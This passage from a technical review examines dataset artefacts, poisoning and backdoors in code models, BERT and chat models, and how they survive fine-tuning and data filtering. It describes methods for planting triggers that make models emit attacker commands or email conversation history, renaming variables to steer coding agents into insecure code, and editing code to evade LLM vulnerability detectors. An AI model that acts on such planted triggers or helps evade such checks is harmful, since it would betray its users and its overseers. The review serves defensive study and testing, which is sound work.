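It also covers only search and summarisation, so it does not explain the highest success rates, which were in defect detection. For that task, the researchers retrained CodeBERT, changing one of seven training settings at a time, such as the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. The existing triggers still worked about 40% of the time. This suggests that the settings are not the cause, but the fine-tuning data, the pretraining data or the model's design still could be.

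### Transfer between code models

An attacker often cannot search the target model for triggers directly and has to find them using another model. *Securing Code Understanding* found that triggers usually lost some of their effect when transferred to a different model. They kept more of their effect between different models fine-tuned on the same dataset than between two copies of the same model, one fine-tuned on Python and the other on Java.

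This suggests that the fine-tuning data is a source of the weakness, but the comparison was uneven. When the models shared a dataset, the researchers optimised each trigger on two models and tested it on a third, whereas for Python and Java they optimised it on only one. Triggers optimised on two models tend to work more widely, as in Tao and colleagues' image experiments, so the shared dataset may explain less of the difference than it appears to.

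The researchers also tested whether triggers transfer to GPT-3.5, a much larger closed model. They trained a model with 350 million parameters to imitate GPT-3.5's summaries of Java code, then searched the imitation for triggers. The trigger for changing "open" to "close" worked on GPT-3.5 12% of the time. Two others worked on the imitation but failed on GPT-3.5, and the search found no working trigger for the fourth target. This shows that transfer to a large model can happen, but GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and one partial success in four attempts is weak evidence about its successors.

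### Sentence structure as a stand-in for subject

Shaib and colleagues study syntactic templates, a less visible kind of artefact because a sentence can follow one without containing any suspicious word. To test whether models learn to link grammar with subject matter, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models, whose training data is public, on 21,606 statements built from facts in Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own template. They then asked the models for the same facts using either the usual template or one from another domain. The table shows how often the 13-billion-parameter model answered correctly.

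| Wording of the prompt | Usual template | Template from another domain |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words with the same grammar | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The fall from 0.94 to 0.40 is large, and bigger models also fell, from 0.93 to 0.42 at 1 billion parameters and from 0.92 to 0.51 at 7 billion. In the antonym tests, the model kept giving the usual answer even when the wording reversed the prompt's meaning.

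But random words in the same sequence of parts of speech produced the expected answer only 13% of the time, so grammar alone was not controlling the answer. The nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which still got the answer "France", is therefore not typical of these results. The synonyms and antonyms replaced only some of a template's words, so the model may have been responding to the words that stayed the same.

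The design of the dataset also made a fall in performance likely. To avoid giving away the subject, Shaib and colleagues wrote every template as a neutral statement that one thing is related to another. For a person with several recorded facts, the template was the main clue to whether the model should supply a birthplace or an occupation, so the training data required the model to use it. The experiment shows that language models can learn the link between template and subject when the data make it useful, but it doesn't show how often they learn it from ordinary text.

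Results were mixed for models without this special training. The table shows accuracy on prompts reworded with synonyms on two datasets, one of short messages labelled by sentiment and one of inference problems.

| Model | Sentiment, same domain | Sentiment, other domain | Inference, same domain | Inference, other domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
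| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

These falls come partly from how Shaib and colleagues sorted the prompts. They assigned a template to an input's domain if the model answered that input correctly with the template's original wording, and to another domain if it did not. A model that got the original question right will usually do better on a reworded version, whether or not it has linked grammar with subject. A fairer test would sort the templates by their frequency in the training data, which is possible for OLMo-2.

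Some of the samples also seem to be very small. Llama 4's same-domain scores on the sentiment data, across all four kinds of rewording, are 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.83, all multiples of one sixth. Shaib and colleagues call their conclusions about GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on these datasets, and they did not test reasoning models. In further tests on OLMo-2-7B and GPT-4o-mini, they found that the same effect could weaken refusals of harmful requests.

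### Tests on more recent models

Recent experiments show that harmless-looking features still steer large models, though most of the experiments do not establish whether the training data are responsible. In *NameTrap*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, which read existing files and write new code. They renamed variables in Python files to suggest a particular kind of security flaw, without adding any instruction or changing how the code ran. They then asked the agents to complete the files and used automatic scanners to check whether the new code contained that flaw.

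| Agent | Random names | Neutral names | Chosen names |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.7% | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Claude Code | 10.0% | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Codex | 7.1% | 3.9% | 24.7% |
| mini-swe-agent | 5.6% | 8.0% | 26.7% |
| Aider | 20.0% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| OpenHands | 10.4% | 1.3% | 23.4% |

All six agents ran on the same Qwen 3.5 model with 27 billion parameters, so the Claude Code and Codex rows don't measure Anthropic's or OpenAI's own models. In further tests with ten language models, some combinations of agent and model reached 75%.

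The rate for unaltered files was zero only because Chang and colleagues had kept just the files that produced no flaw in ten attempts. A file with a true rate of 10% would pass that screen about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Random names are therefore the better comparison, and the chosen names produced the flaw 13 to 36 percentage points more often. This difference may still be somewhat too large, because Chang and colleagues kept a set of chosen names only if it had already produced the flaw in a trial run, which would favour the more susceptible files.

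Names affect how models judge code as well as how they write it. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) tested edits to names, comments and code that never runs. For 87% of the vulnerabilities GPT-4o had previously detected, at least one such edit made the model miss them. The figure was 99% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 44% for GPT-5-mini. The edits used against these three models were developed on other models, so an attacker would not need access to the target's weights.

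Neither study shows that the effective names or comments were dataset artefacts. The agents in Chang and colleagues' study may have been following what the names implied about the surrounding program, which is often what a developer wants. An optimiser produced the edits that hid vulnerabilities, and these may be closer to adversarial noise than to artefacts. To connect either result to the training data, researchers would have to count how often the names occurred there with insecure code or with a "safe" label, and check whether changing those counts changed the model's behaviour.

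In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) come closest to doing this for a modern assistant. They argue that developers assemble post-training data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour, and that models also learn the accidental features of each collection. For example, if the prompts in a coding collection were unusually formal, a model might treat formal language as a request for code. Such a cue fits the definition of an artefact if the type of response is treated as the label.

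To look for failures of this kind, researchers combined features of real training prompts, such as a demand for a yes-or-no answer, and had a language model write new prompts with those features. A second model scored the replies, and the search concentrated on the features that led to the worst replies. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. GPT-5.1 answered a few everyday suggestions beginning with "if" by writing a program.

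For each model, Murray and colleagues report the share of the search's 75 final prompts that produced a given failure. Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradicted the user on 52% of prompts, GPT-5.1 on 23%, a small version of Grok 4.1 on 13%, Gemini 3 on 12% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 9%. The search had selected these prompts because they caused failures, so the percentages greatly overstate how often ordinary users would see such failures. When Murray and colleagues reworded the most successful prompts and sampled each version 100 times, the failures usually recurred in tens of per cent of replies, so they were not just isolated accidents.

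They could trace causes only in Tülu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 whose developers have released all its post-training data. Many of its failures matched identifiable patterns in that data, and experiments that removed some of the data supported the link. The closed models showed the same kinds of failure, so a similar cause is plausible there, though those failures may also have other causes. All these models now have successors. Anyone who can query a new model can repeat the search for failures, but only its developer can check them against the training data.

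## Checking whether the weakness survives fine-tuning

A pretrained model's weaknesses affect people who fine-tune it only if those weaknesses survive the process. A shortcut often persists even when the new data don't contain the artefact and the shortcut no longer helps the model fit them. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) explain why, starting with a linear model.

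### A weight that fine-tuning never changes

The model gives an input x the score w·x, which is the sum of the input's features, each multiplied by its weight. It turns the score into a probability with the logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For an example whose label y is 0 or 1, the gradient of the logistic loss is

(σ(w·x) − y)x.

The part in brackets is a single number, so each training step changes the weights by a multiple of x. However long fine-tuning lasts, the total change is a weighted sum of the fine-tuning inputs, which means it lies in their span. If a direction v is at right angles to every fine-tuning input, fine-tuning never changes w·v, the model's sensitivity to v. Salman and colleagues describe the training as minimising squared loss but give the logistic gradient. The argument works for both losses, because each gradient is a number times x.

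Fine-tuning always leaves some directions unchanged when there are fewer examples than features. For example, with 1,000 images of 150,528 numbers each, at least 149,528 independent directions stay the same.

Suppose a pretrained model uses two features, an object's shape and a yellow square, with weights (2, 3). The fine-tuning images never contain the square, so its feature is always 0. For an image (1, 0) with label 1, the model's probability is σ(2) = 0.88 and the gradient is (−0.12, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, the shape's weight rises from 2 to 2.012, while the square's weight stays at 3. If the pretrained model already fits the new data well, the weights will still be about (2, 3) after fine-tuning. An object of the other class, (−1, 0), then scores −2, and the model correctly gives label 1 a probability of only 12%. Adding the square produces (−1, 1), which scores −2 + 3 = 1,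 so the probability rises to 73% and the model predicts the wrong class.

The attack can still fail if the square's weight stays the same. If fine-tuning raised the shape's weight above 3, the square could no longer flip the prediction for this input.

Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. This reduces the square's weight, but slowly. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on 970 photographs of cats and dogs with a learning rate of 0.005, a weight decay of 0.00005, and momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next and here multiplies the effect of the decay about tenfold. With these settings, each step would shrink an unused weight by about 2.5 parts in a million, so the roughly 100 steps of training would lower it from 3 to 2.999. Bringing the weight below 2, where the square stops flipping the input in the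 example, would take about 160,000 steps.

In a deep network the argument holds only approximately. The last layer works on features that earlier layers compute, and a filter in those layers that responds to the yellow square may also respond to yellow petals. Fine-tuning on flowers can therefore change the network's response to the square even if no training image contains one. Many optimisers also rescale each weight's update separately, so the total change does not stay exactly within the span of the inputs.

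Some developers freeze the network except for its last layer, which they replace with a new one trained from random weights. The linear argument does not explain why the weakness persists in this case, because the old last layer is gone. The frozen layers, however, still respond to the square as they did before. If they turn the square into the same internal features as a dog's fur, the new last layer will probably assign the image to whichever of its own classes looks most like a dog.

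### Yellow squares, tennis balls and chain-link fences

To measure bias transfer in real networks, Salman and colleagues planted an artefact in ImageNet by adding a yellow square to some of the dog photographs. They left the labels unchanged and trained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset. They then adapted this network to smaller datasets, including ones of flowers, cars, aircraft and food. None of the training images in these datasets contained the square. Their attack success rate was the share of images the model classified correctly without the square that it got wrong once they added it. As a control, they ran the same test on a network pretrained on the original ImageNet.

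When only the last layer was retrained, the network pretrained on the altered ImageNet was more sensitive to the square on all the datasets. Fine-tuning all the layers weakened the transfer but did not stop it. ResNet-18 may be unusually vulnerable, though. Salman and colleagues repeated the experiment with other architectures, using CIFAR-10 as the new task, and under full fine-tuning all of them resisted the square better than ResNet-18.

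Adding the square to more of the dog photographs made the pretrained model more sensitive to it. After fine-tuning, however, the amount of bias transfer did not depend on how common the square had been. How often an artefact occurs in the pretraining corpus may therefore be a poor guide to how much it will affect a downstream model.

Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adding the square at random to images of every class in the new dataset. In the linear example, this would make the square's feature non-zero during fine-tuning, and training would push its weight towards zero. This removed the bias when they tuned all the layers, but did not fully remove it when they retrained only the last one, probably because the frozen layers mix the square with useful features and the last layer cannot discard the square without losing them too.

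Less artificial features transfer too. In one experiment, the pretraining photographs of dogs always included people and those of cats never did. After fine-tuning on cats and dogs without any people, the model was still highly sensitive to people, even with all layers tuned. In another, the task was to tell old faces from young ones, and the pretraining data contained four times as many old men as young men and four times as many young women as old women. The model still tended to call men old after fine-tuning on women only, with equal numbers of old and young. Adding men to the fine-tuning data did not remove the bias when the earlier layers stayed frozen. (The paper describes this last dataset as half men in one place and a fifth men in another.)

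Salman and colleagues had strengthened the bias in all these experiments, so they also looked for artefacts that ImageNet already contained. A yellow circle makes an ImageNet model more likely to predict "tennis ball", and a chain-like pattern makes it more likely to predict "chain-link fence". CIFAR-10 has neither class. They overlaid each pattern on every CIFAR-10 test image and compared models fine-tuned from ImageNet with models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The fine-tuned models' predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes, whether or not the earlier layers were frozen, while the models trained from scratch were largely unaffected.

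This is good evidence that the weakness came from pretraining, although the two kinds of model also differ in everything else learned from ImageNet. An ImageNet model trained without the tennis balls would be a stricter comparison. An attacker has less choice here than with a planted trigger, because the fine-tuned model no longer has a "tennis ball" output and the attacker has to find out which class the circle now makes more likely.

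### Backdoors planted before anyone knows the task

An attacker who publishes a tampered language model doesn't know whether users will fine-tune it to classify reviews, answer questions or find names in text. Early attacks on pretrained models required the attacker to guess the task. In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) removed the need to guess by attacking the model's internal representation of text. They trained a clean model further on sentences with rare trigger words added, and replaced the word the model was supposed to predict with a random one. The model learned to produce a wrong representation whenever a trigger appeared.

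A user then adds a few new layers for their own task and fine-tunes the model on clean data. The rare words hardly ever occur in that data, so nothing in it corrects the faulty representation. Chen and colleagues tested ten kinds of downstream task, and triggers lowered performance by up to 100%. The attack causes errors but does not let the attacker choose which wrong answer the model gives.

Later attacks tie each trigger to a fixed representation. In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on BERT using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. In a clean BERT, adding a trigger word hardly changed a sentence's representation (0.97). In a backdoored one, the similarity between a sentence with and without the trigger was only 0.08, while different sentences containing the trigger had a similarity of 0.99. The trigger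 thus replaces almost everything the model had encoded about the sentence, so a classifier built on top gets nearly the same vector for every triggered input and will usually give the same answer, whatever its task. The attacker can find out which answer by querying the classifier.

Fine-tuning also complicates detection because it shifts the vectors, so a defender who has recorded suspicious ones in the pretrained model may not recognise them afterwards. The trigger words stay the same, so Zhao and colleagues search for words that produce a tight, separate cluster of representations. They report detection recall of at least 98.3% in experiments on 15 pretrained models and nine tasks. Like other tests that look for unusual clusters, this search could miss natural backdoors.

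### Shortcuts that fine-tuning creates

Fine-tuning can also add a shortcut that the pretrained model did not have. *LoRA Users Beware* (Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune large models with fewer computing resources. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and learns a correction to them, which is the product of two thin matrices. The rank is the shorter dimension of each matrix. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 17 million weights, a correction of rank 1 has 8,192 trainable numbers and one of rank 64 has about 524,000.

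For their main result, the researchers inserted one date into each training review of one class but not the other. They then put a date into each of the 25,000 test reviews and counted the model's answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Answered class 0 | Answered class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No dates added | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| A date in every class 0 review | 24,686 | 314 |
| A date in every class 1 review | 512 | 24,488 |

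When each review contained a single date, the models therefore gave the associated answer about 98% to 99% of the time. But the training data was an extreme case, because the date appeared in every training example of one class and in none of the other. The date predicted the label perfectly, so the model could reach full training accuracy without learning anything about film reviews.

Smaller doses produced much smaller effects, but the size of these effects is hard to interpret. In most experiments, Mateos Salles and colleagues measured the gap, which is accuracy on a test set with tokens placed as in training minus accuracy on clean text. If half of one class's examples contain tokens, only a quarter of a balanced two-class test set changes, so the gap cannot exceed 25 points. With five classes, it cannot exceed about 10. The smallest model, with 22 million parameters, had a gap of 10.04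 points on a five-class set of common-sense questions. This is essentially the maximum, so the model's correct answers in that class depended almost entirely on the tokens.

On film reviews, with tokens making up 10% of the text in half of one class's reviews, the gap for Llama-3-8B was below 1 point. A model that already classifies 96% of those reviews correctly could gain only 1 point from the tokens (4% of the 25% of reviews that contain them), even if it always followed them. The small gap is therefore not evidence that larger models resist the shortcut. To find out how much control the tokens give an attacker, a tester has to put them into reviews of the opposite class, as in the main result. Size does not guarantee protection, since a model with 24 billion parameters had a gap of 12.3 points.

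Mateos Salles and colleagues also conclude that a higher rank makes a model more vulnerable to a single token but less vulnerable to many. Their explanation is that one direction is enough to represent the token, while extra rank helps the model learn from the rest of the text when the token alone cannot explain the labels. One exception is a 335-million-parameter model trained with single dates, for which the gap fell slightly as the rank rose, from about 4.2 points to 3.6. Longer training reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. For the smallest model at rank 1, the gap fell from 20.1 points after 500 steps to 5.3 after 30,000.

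The problem also occurs when all of a model's weights are tuned, not just with LoRA. A later thesis, *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), reports gaps of 1.5 to 14.8 points for five models tuned this way. The largest gap was for a 3-billion-parameter model whose gap under LoRA had been 1.2 to 8.6 points, though the doses may have differed.

The thesis describes one exception. Mateos Salles fine-tuned CLIP on CIFAR-10 with LoRA, using coloured patches in place of dates. When he tuned only the image encoder, as an ordinary classifier, the gap was 77 to 89 points if every image had a patch specific to its class, but only 3 to 4 points if 75% of images had one. When he tuned all of CLIP with its contrastive objective, which matches each image to a caption such as "An image of a dog", the gap was usually below 0.1 points, even with patches on every image of a class.

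Mateos Salles suggests that the captions act as an anchor because they never mention the patch. This is not very convincing, because if a patch always appears with the dog caption, a model can match images to captions better by learning to associate the two. A simpler possibility is that CLIP could already recognise most CIFAR-10 images, so training had little error left to reduce, whereas the separate classifier had to learn its classes from scratch.

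A small gap also does not show whether a model ignores the patch or gets the image right both with and without it. The gap stayed near zero even for patches as large as the whole image. If those patches were opaque, a model that ignored them should have failed on the patched images, so the model tested may have learned to recognise the patches. Contrastive training offers no general protection, since Carlini and colleagues' planted images changed a CLIP model's answers.

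### Planted text and the later stages of training

Language models usually go through several stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. Preference training then teaches it to favour better answers over worse ones, often with direct preference optimisation. Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. One might expect these stages to remove behaviour planted during pretraining if all their data is clean.

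According to Hu and colleagues, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) showed that planted behaviours could survive both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The planted text imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. Two later studies adapted the paper's methods and reached quite different results.

Graf and colleagues tested the company preferences described earlier, such as favouring Boeing over Airbus. They fine-tuned each pretrained model on clean chat and safety data, then measured the preference again. The table shows the results for models whose pretraining data was 0.1% planted text.

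| Model size | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

The larger models clearly lost more of the effect. The exact shares are less certain. The researchers tested each model on only 20 held-out questions per pair of companies, so differences of a point or two mean little. With smaller doses, the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept somewhat more, about a fifth of the shift.

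As in the yellow-square experiments, the dose mattered much less after fine-tuning than before. At 1.3 billion parameters, doses of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% left shifts of 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points. The format of the planted text had some effect. Questions and answers marked "Q" and "A" left a shift of 2.2 points in the largest model, but the same kind of text without markers left none.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with their command-line backdoor surviving more often in larger models. They compared two kinds of planted text. Demonstrations were fake conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the attacker's command. Declarations were ordinary documents, such as changelogs and forum answers, that stated the link between trigger and command as fact. The trigger was either a file path containing a company's name or a rare string of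 punctuation. The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three training runs.

| Planted text and trigger | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations, file path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Declarations, rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
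| Demonstrations, file path | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Demonstrations, rare string | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model seldom produced the command because it had not yet learned the chat format used in their tests. Fine-tuning taught it the format and how to issue commands, so the planted link could then affect its behaviour. The later training stages changed little.

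Counting any success in 32 attempts raises these rates. A rate of 92.7% would correspond to about an 8% chance per attempt if every attempt were equally likely to succeed, and to a higher average if the chance varies between prompts. Results varied between training runs, especially for smaller models. At 1.7 billion parameters, the final rate for the file path ranged from 24% to 84% across three runs, so one model that appears clean is weak evidence about the next one trained the same way.

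The difference between the two triggers may come partly from the prompts. The prompts with the file path were setup requests, and one example asked the agent to use a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script was a natural response. For the rare string, the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything. The controls they describe used other command-line tasks, not the same setup requests with a different path. Some of the 92.7% may therefore depend on the kind of request as well as on the path. But the model could not have guessed the attacker's web address, and clean models never produced the command.

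A backdoor planted during one round of fine-tuning can also survive another. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used input length as the trigger. They added as few as 90 long examples with the attacker's chosen output to the fine-tuning data, which was enough to make the model misbehave when an input passed a certain length, even though the text itself was ordinary. This works because language models receive each token's position as well as its identity. By changing these signals separately, Wen and colleagues found that the model responded to the relative positions available to its attention mechanism, not to padding or the physical length of the sequence.

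A long conversation can activate such a trigger without any action by an attacker. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes a demonstration in which the model tried to email the conversation history in 75% of trials once the conversation exceeded 700 tokens. After substantial retraining on an unrelated task, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time, according to the article.

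### Why some planted behaviour lasts and some does not

One possible explanation, based on the linear model, is that fine-tuning changes a model's response to inputs like those in the fine-tuning data and may leave other responses alone. The company preferences had no trigger and affected answers to ordinary questions, so training on chat data could easily change them. The rare punctuation and the file paths were much less likely to occur in clean post-training data. Weight decay also could not have eroded the backdoor in the agents, because Hu and colleagues set it to zero for supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and the reinforcement learning was brief.

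Input length falls between these cases, because every fine-tuning example has a length. Clean data that include many long inputs with normal outputs contradict the backdoor, but if all the examples are short, the backdoor may be unaffected. The figure of 40% is therefore hard to apply to another model without knowing how long the retraining examples were.

Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the demonstrations used the same triggers as the declarations but rarely survived at any size. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which clean conversations can overwrite, while declarations teach something closer to a fact, which the conversations do not correct. This would also help to explain why Graf and colleagues, who planted questions and answers, got results closer to those for demonstrations than to those for declarations.

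The variety of the planted text may matter as well. Graf and colleagues drew their planted text for each model from 40 short examples. At the highest dose, the 1.3-billion-parameter model must have been trained on each example tens of thousands of times. Hu and colleagues generated documents on 10,000 topics in up to 50 styles, and the finished backdoor worked as well on new file paths as on those in the planted text. Neither study varied only the number of distinct examples, so the size of any effect is unknown.

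Finally, the studies measure different things. An average shift in preference can shrink to almost nothing while a rare action still occurs once in 32 attempts. The increase with model size in one study is therefore compatible with the decrease in the other. Neither trend can safely be extended to today's largest models, which are far bigger than any tested.

### A test for someone adopting a pretrained model

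Anyone who fine-tunes a classifier can make the comparison that Salman and colleagues made with the tennis ball. The test covers only features the adopter already suspects, which can come from a search of the pretraining corpus, published weaknesses of the same model or trigger inversion. The adopter trains two models on the same clean data, one starting from the pretrained model and one from scratch. If the model trained from scratch is too inaccurate to be useful, the adopter can instead fine-tune a model pretrained on a different corpus, although the two corpora may share artefacts.

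Next, the adopter adds each feature to held-out inputs and counts how often each model's answer changes to each class. A harmless feature of the same size serves as a control. Suppose one of the classes is "bird", and the adopter adds a yellow circle or a grey one to 400 images of other objects. The table shows invented figures for the share of these images that each model calls "bird".

| Model | Yellow circle | Grey circle |
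|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from the pretrained model | 34% | 9% |
| Trained from scratch | 6% | 5% |

The yellow circle raises the rate 25 points above the control's in the fine-tuned model and 1 point above it in the other model, so pretraining probably accounts for about 24 of the 25 points. The standard error is roughly 3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An adopter who tests many features and classes should use a stricter threshold, as in a search for artefacts in data, and confirm any finding on new images.

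The adopter should repeat the same test whenever the fine-tuning method changes, since a shortcut that disappears when all layers are tuned may remain when only the last layer is tuned. If the fine-tuning data come from an outside source, the adopter should also look for features that accompany one label in that data and add them to inputs with a different label. This would reveal a shortcut like the inserted dates. Comparing two models trained on the same data could miss such a shortcut because both would learn it.

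The adopter has to test a language model or agent as a finished system, with its real chat format, because a backdoor may hardly show before supervised fine-tuning. The adopter should also vary the length of the input while keeping its meaning the same. Help Net Security suggests comparing prompts of 500 and 5,000 tokens. A longer prompt can make a task harder, so the adopter should look for a sudden change in behaviour, such as an unrequested tool call, rather than a gradual loss of quality.

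Detecting rare failures takes many attempts. The 10.5% success rate for the rare string was counted over 32 attempts, so the rate per attempt could be as low as 0.35%. At that rate, a tester who already had the right trigger would need about 850 attempts on different prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once. If n attempts produce no failures, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate for that trigger and kind of prompt is below about 3/n, or 1% after 300 attempts.

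## Cleaning the data: what filters and rewriting remove

A team that controls its own training data can try to remove artefacts before training. It usually starts by checking where the data came from. Routine filters then discard low-quality material, and some teams also search for suspicious examples, rewrite the text or rebalance the labels. Developers introduced most of these steps to improve accuracy or save computing time, so any protection against attack is largely a side effect.

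### Checking the source

The file hashes that Carlini and colleagues recommended for image datasets can show whether a file has changed since it was hashed, but not whether it was harmless to begin with. If an attacker planted a picture before the maintainers computed the hashes, every unaltered copy will match. Images with natural artefacts, such as a watermarked photo of a carton, will also pass.

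Teams can also block sources they know to be hostile. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that people use against AI crawlers. One of them, Poison Fountain, generates text and code with deliberate errors. A website's owner can forward a crawler's requests to it, so that the crawler saves this faulty material instead of the site's real pages. Other tools, called tarpits, trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl saved 564 distinct documents from three addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as running such tools.

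A blocklist built from those Reddit posts would have excluded all 564 documents. But it would have missed another 4,353 in Common Crawl, 88.5% of the tool output that Zhang and colleagues found, because they came from two sites that none of the posts in the study disclosed. Both sites belong to the developer of a tarpit called Iocaine.

Fingerprints of known bad documents don't work against Poison Fountain, because it generates a new response to every request. Common Crawl's 14 captures from the service were all different. Blocking the service's own address doesn't block websites that forward its output under their own names.

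Graf and colleagues suggest, but did not test, some checks against planted comments. A team could strip comments from pages or filter them separately, give less weight to pages that anyone can post on, or compare successive snapshots of a page and flag new user-submitted text. Stripping comments would be the most direct approach, but it would also remove some useful discussion. Comparing snapshots would flag every active comment section, and it can't help with a page that the crawler visited only once.

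### Routine quality filters

Ordinary filtering discards most web text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), filters modelled on those behind RefinedWeb, a widely used web corpus, left 13% of the data. If planted text survived at the same rate as other text, its share of the corpus would stay the same, but an attacker who needed a fixed number of documents to survive would have to plant nearly eight times as many. For stronger protection, the filters would have to remove planted text more often than clean text.

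To test what filtering removes, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 Poison Fountain responses in August 2026. Three researchers checked 322 of them by hand and found false facts, invented or misused programming functions, or broken logic in 68%. The team then ran the text through reconstructions of the pipelines used to build three open English-language corpora. The table shows how much of each kind of material survived.

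| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The comparison with unfiltered pages is a little unfair, because only 28.1% of those pages were in English and the pipelines discard other languages. If nearly all the pages that passed were in English, about 31% of English pages passed FineWeb's filters, 54% passed C4's and 0.7% passed DCLM-baseline's. Poison Fountain text therefore passed less often than an ordinary English page in two pipelines and about as often in the third.

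Most of the removals came from a single rule that requires most words in a document to contain a letter, and the errors played no part. Poison Fountain's text can fail this rule because it resembles technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols. The rule removed real documentation even more often.

The quality classifiers scored the poisoned text higher than real web pages. Used alone, DCLM-baseline's classifier would keep 42.6% of Poison Fountain text and 11.2% of real English pages. Another classifier, which rates how educational a page is, gave Poison Fountain text an average score of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for pages already in FineWeb.

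A quality classifier learns from examples of good and ordinary pages, then estimates which kind a new page resembles. DCLM-baseline's classifier uses fastText, a simple method that represents a document roughly as the average of learned vectors for its words and short phrases. If someone changes "water boils at 100 degrees" to "water boils at 10 degrees" in a 500-word article, that average barely changes. The classifier can't check facts or run code to see whether it works. Its score measures whether a page reads like good writing, so a fluent page of false statements can score well.

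Larger models could check some of the content, but may not do so reliably. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the definitions of a defect that the human checkers had used. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans agreed with one another at 0.92.

Filters for program code had even less effect. The pipeline behind StarCoder2, an open code model, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Among the hand-checked samples, 66.5% were defective before filtering and 65.2% afterwards. StarCoder2's developers took their code from public repositories rather than crawled web pages, so someone would have to upload the poisoned code to a repository before it could reach this pipeline.

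These filters can depend heavily on formatting. Zhang and colleagues filled a tarpit's pages with computer-generated nonsense and changed one feature of the layout at a time. FineWeb's filters passed 91.9% of the pages when paragraphs ended with full stops, but 16.4% when they didn't. DCLM-baseline's pipeline rejected all the pages in both versions.

Poison Fountain's errors vary from one document to the next, so they seem more likely to make a model slightly less accurate than to teach it a particular shortcut, though the study did not train any models on them. The study also tested three published sets of poisoned data from attacks with a demonstrated effect: film reviews with a rare trigger word, code with a hidden vulnerability, and conversations in which a trigger leads to harmful answers. Each set's survival rate was within 6.4 percentage points of the rate for the same data without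 the poison, and in some pipelines the poisoned conversations survived more often than the clean ones. The rare word lowered the reviews' survival rate by 3.4 points, but only because of a perplexity filter that the published pipelines don't include.

Deduplication, another routine step, removes near-identical documents. It would have cut one home-made tarpit's contribution to Common Crawl from 179 pages to 55, because the tarpit served the same pages under many addresses. It can also remove some natural artefacts, such as the repeated birthday-cake pictures in CC3M. It did not affect how many of Graf and colleagues' planted comments survived, each of which was on a different page.

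Attackers may not gain much by tailoring their wording to the filters. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived filtering, and the survival rate did not rise significantly. This fits their earlier finding that whether a comment survives depends mostly on the page around it.

### Deleting examples with suspicious words

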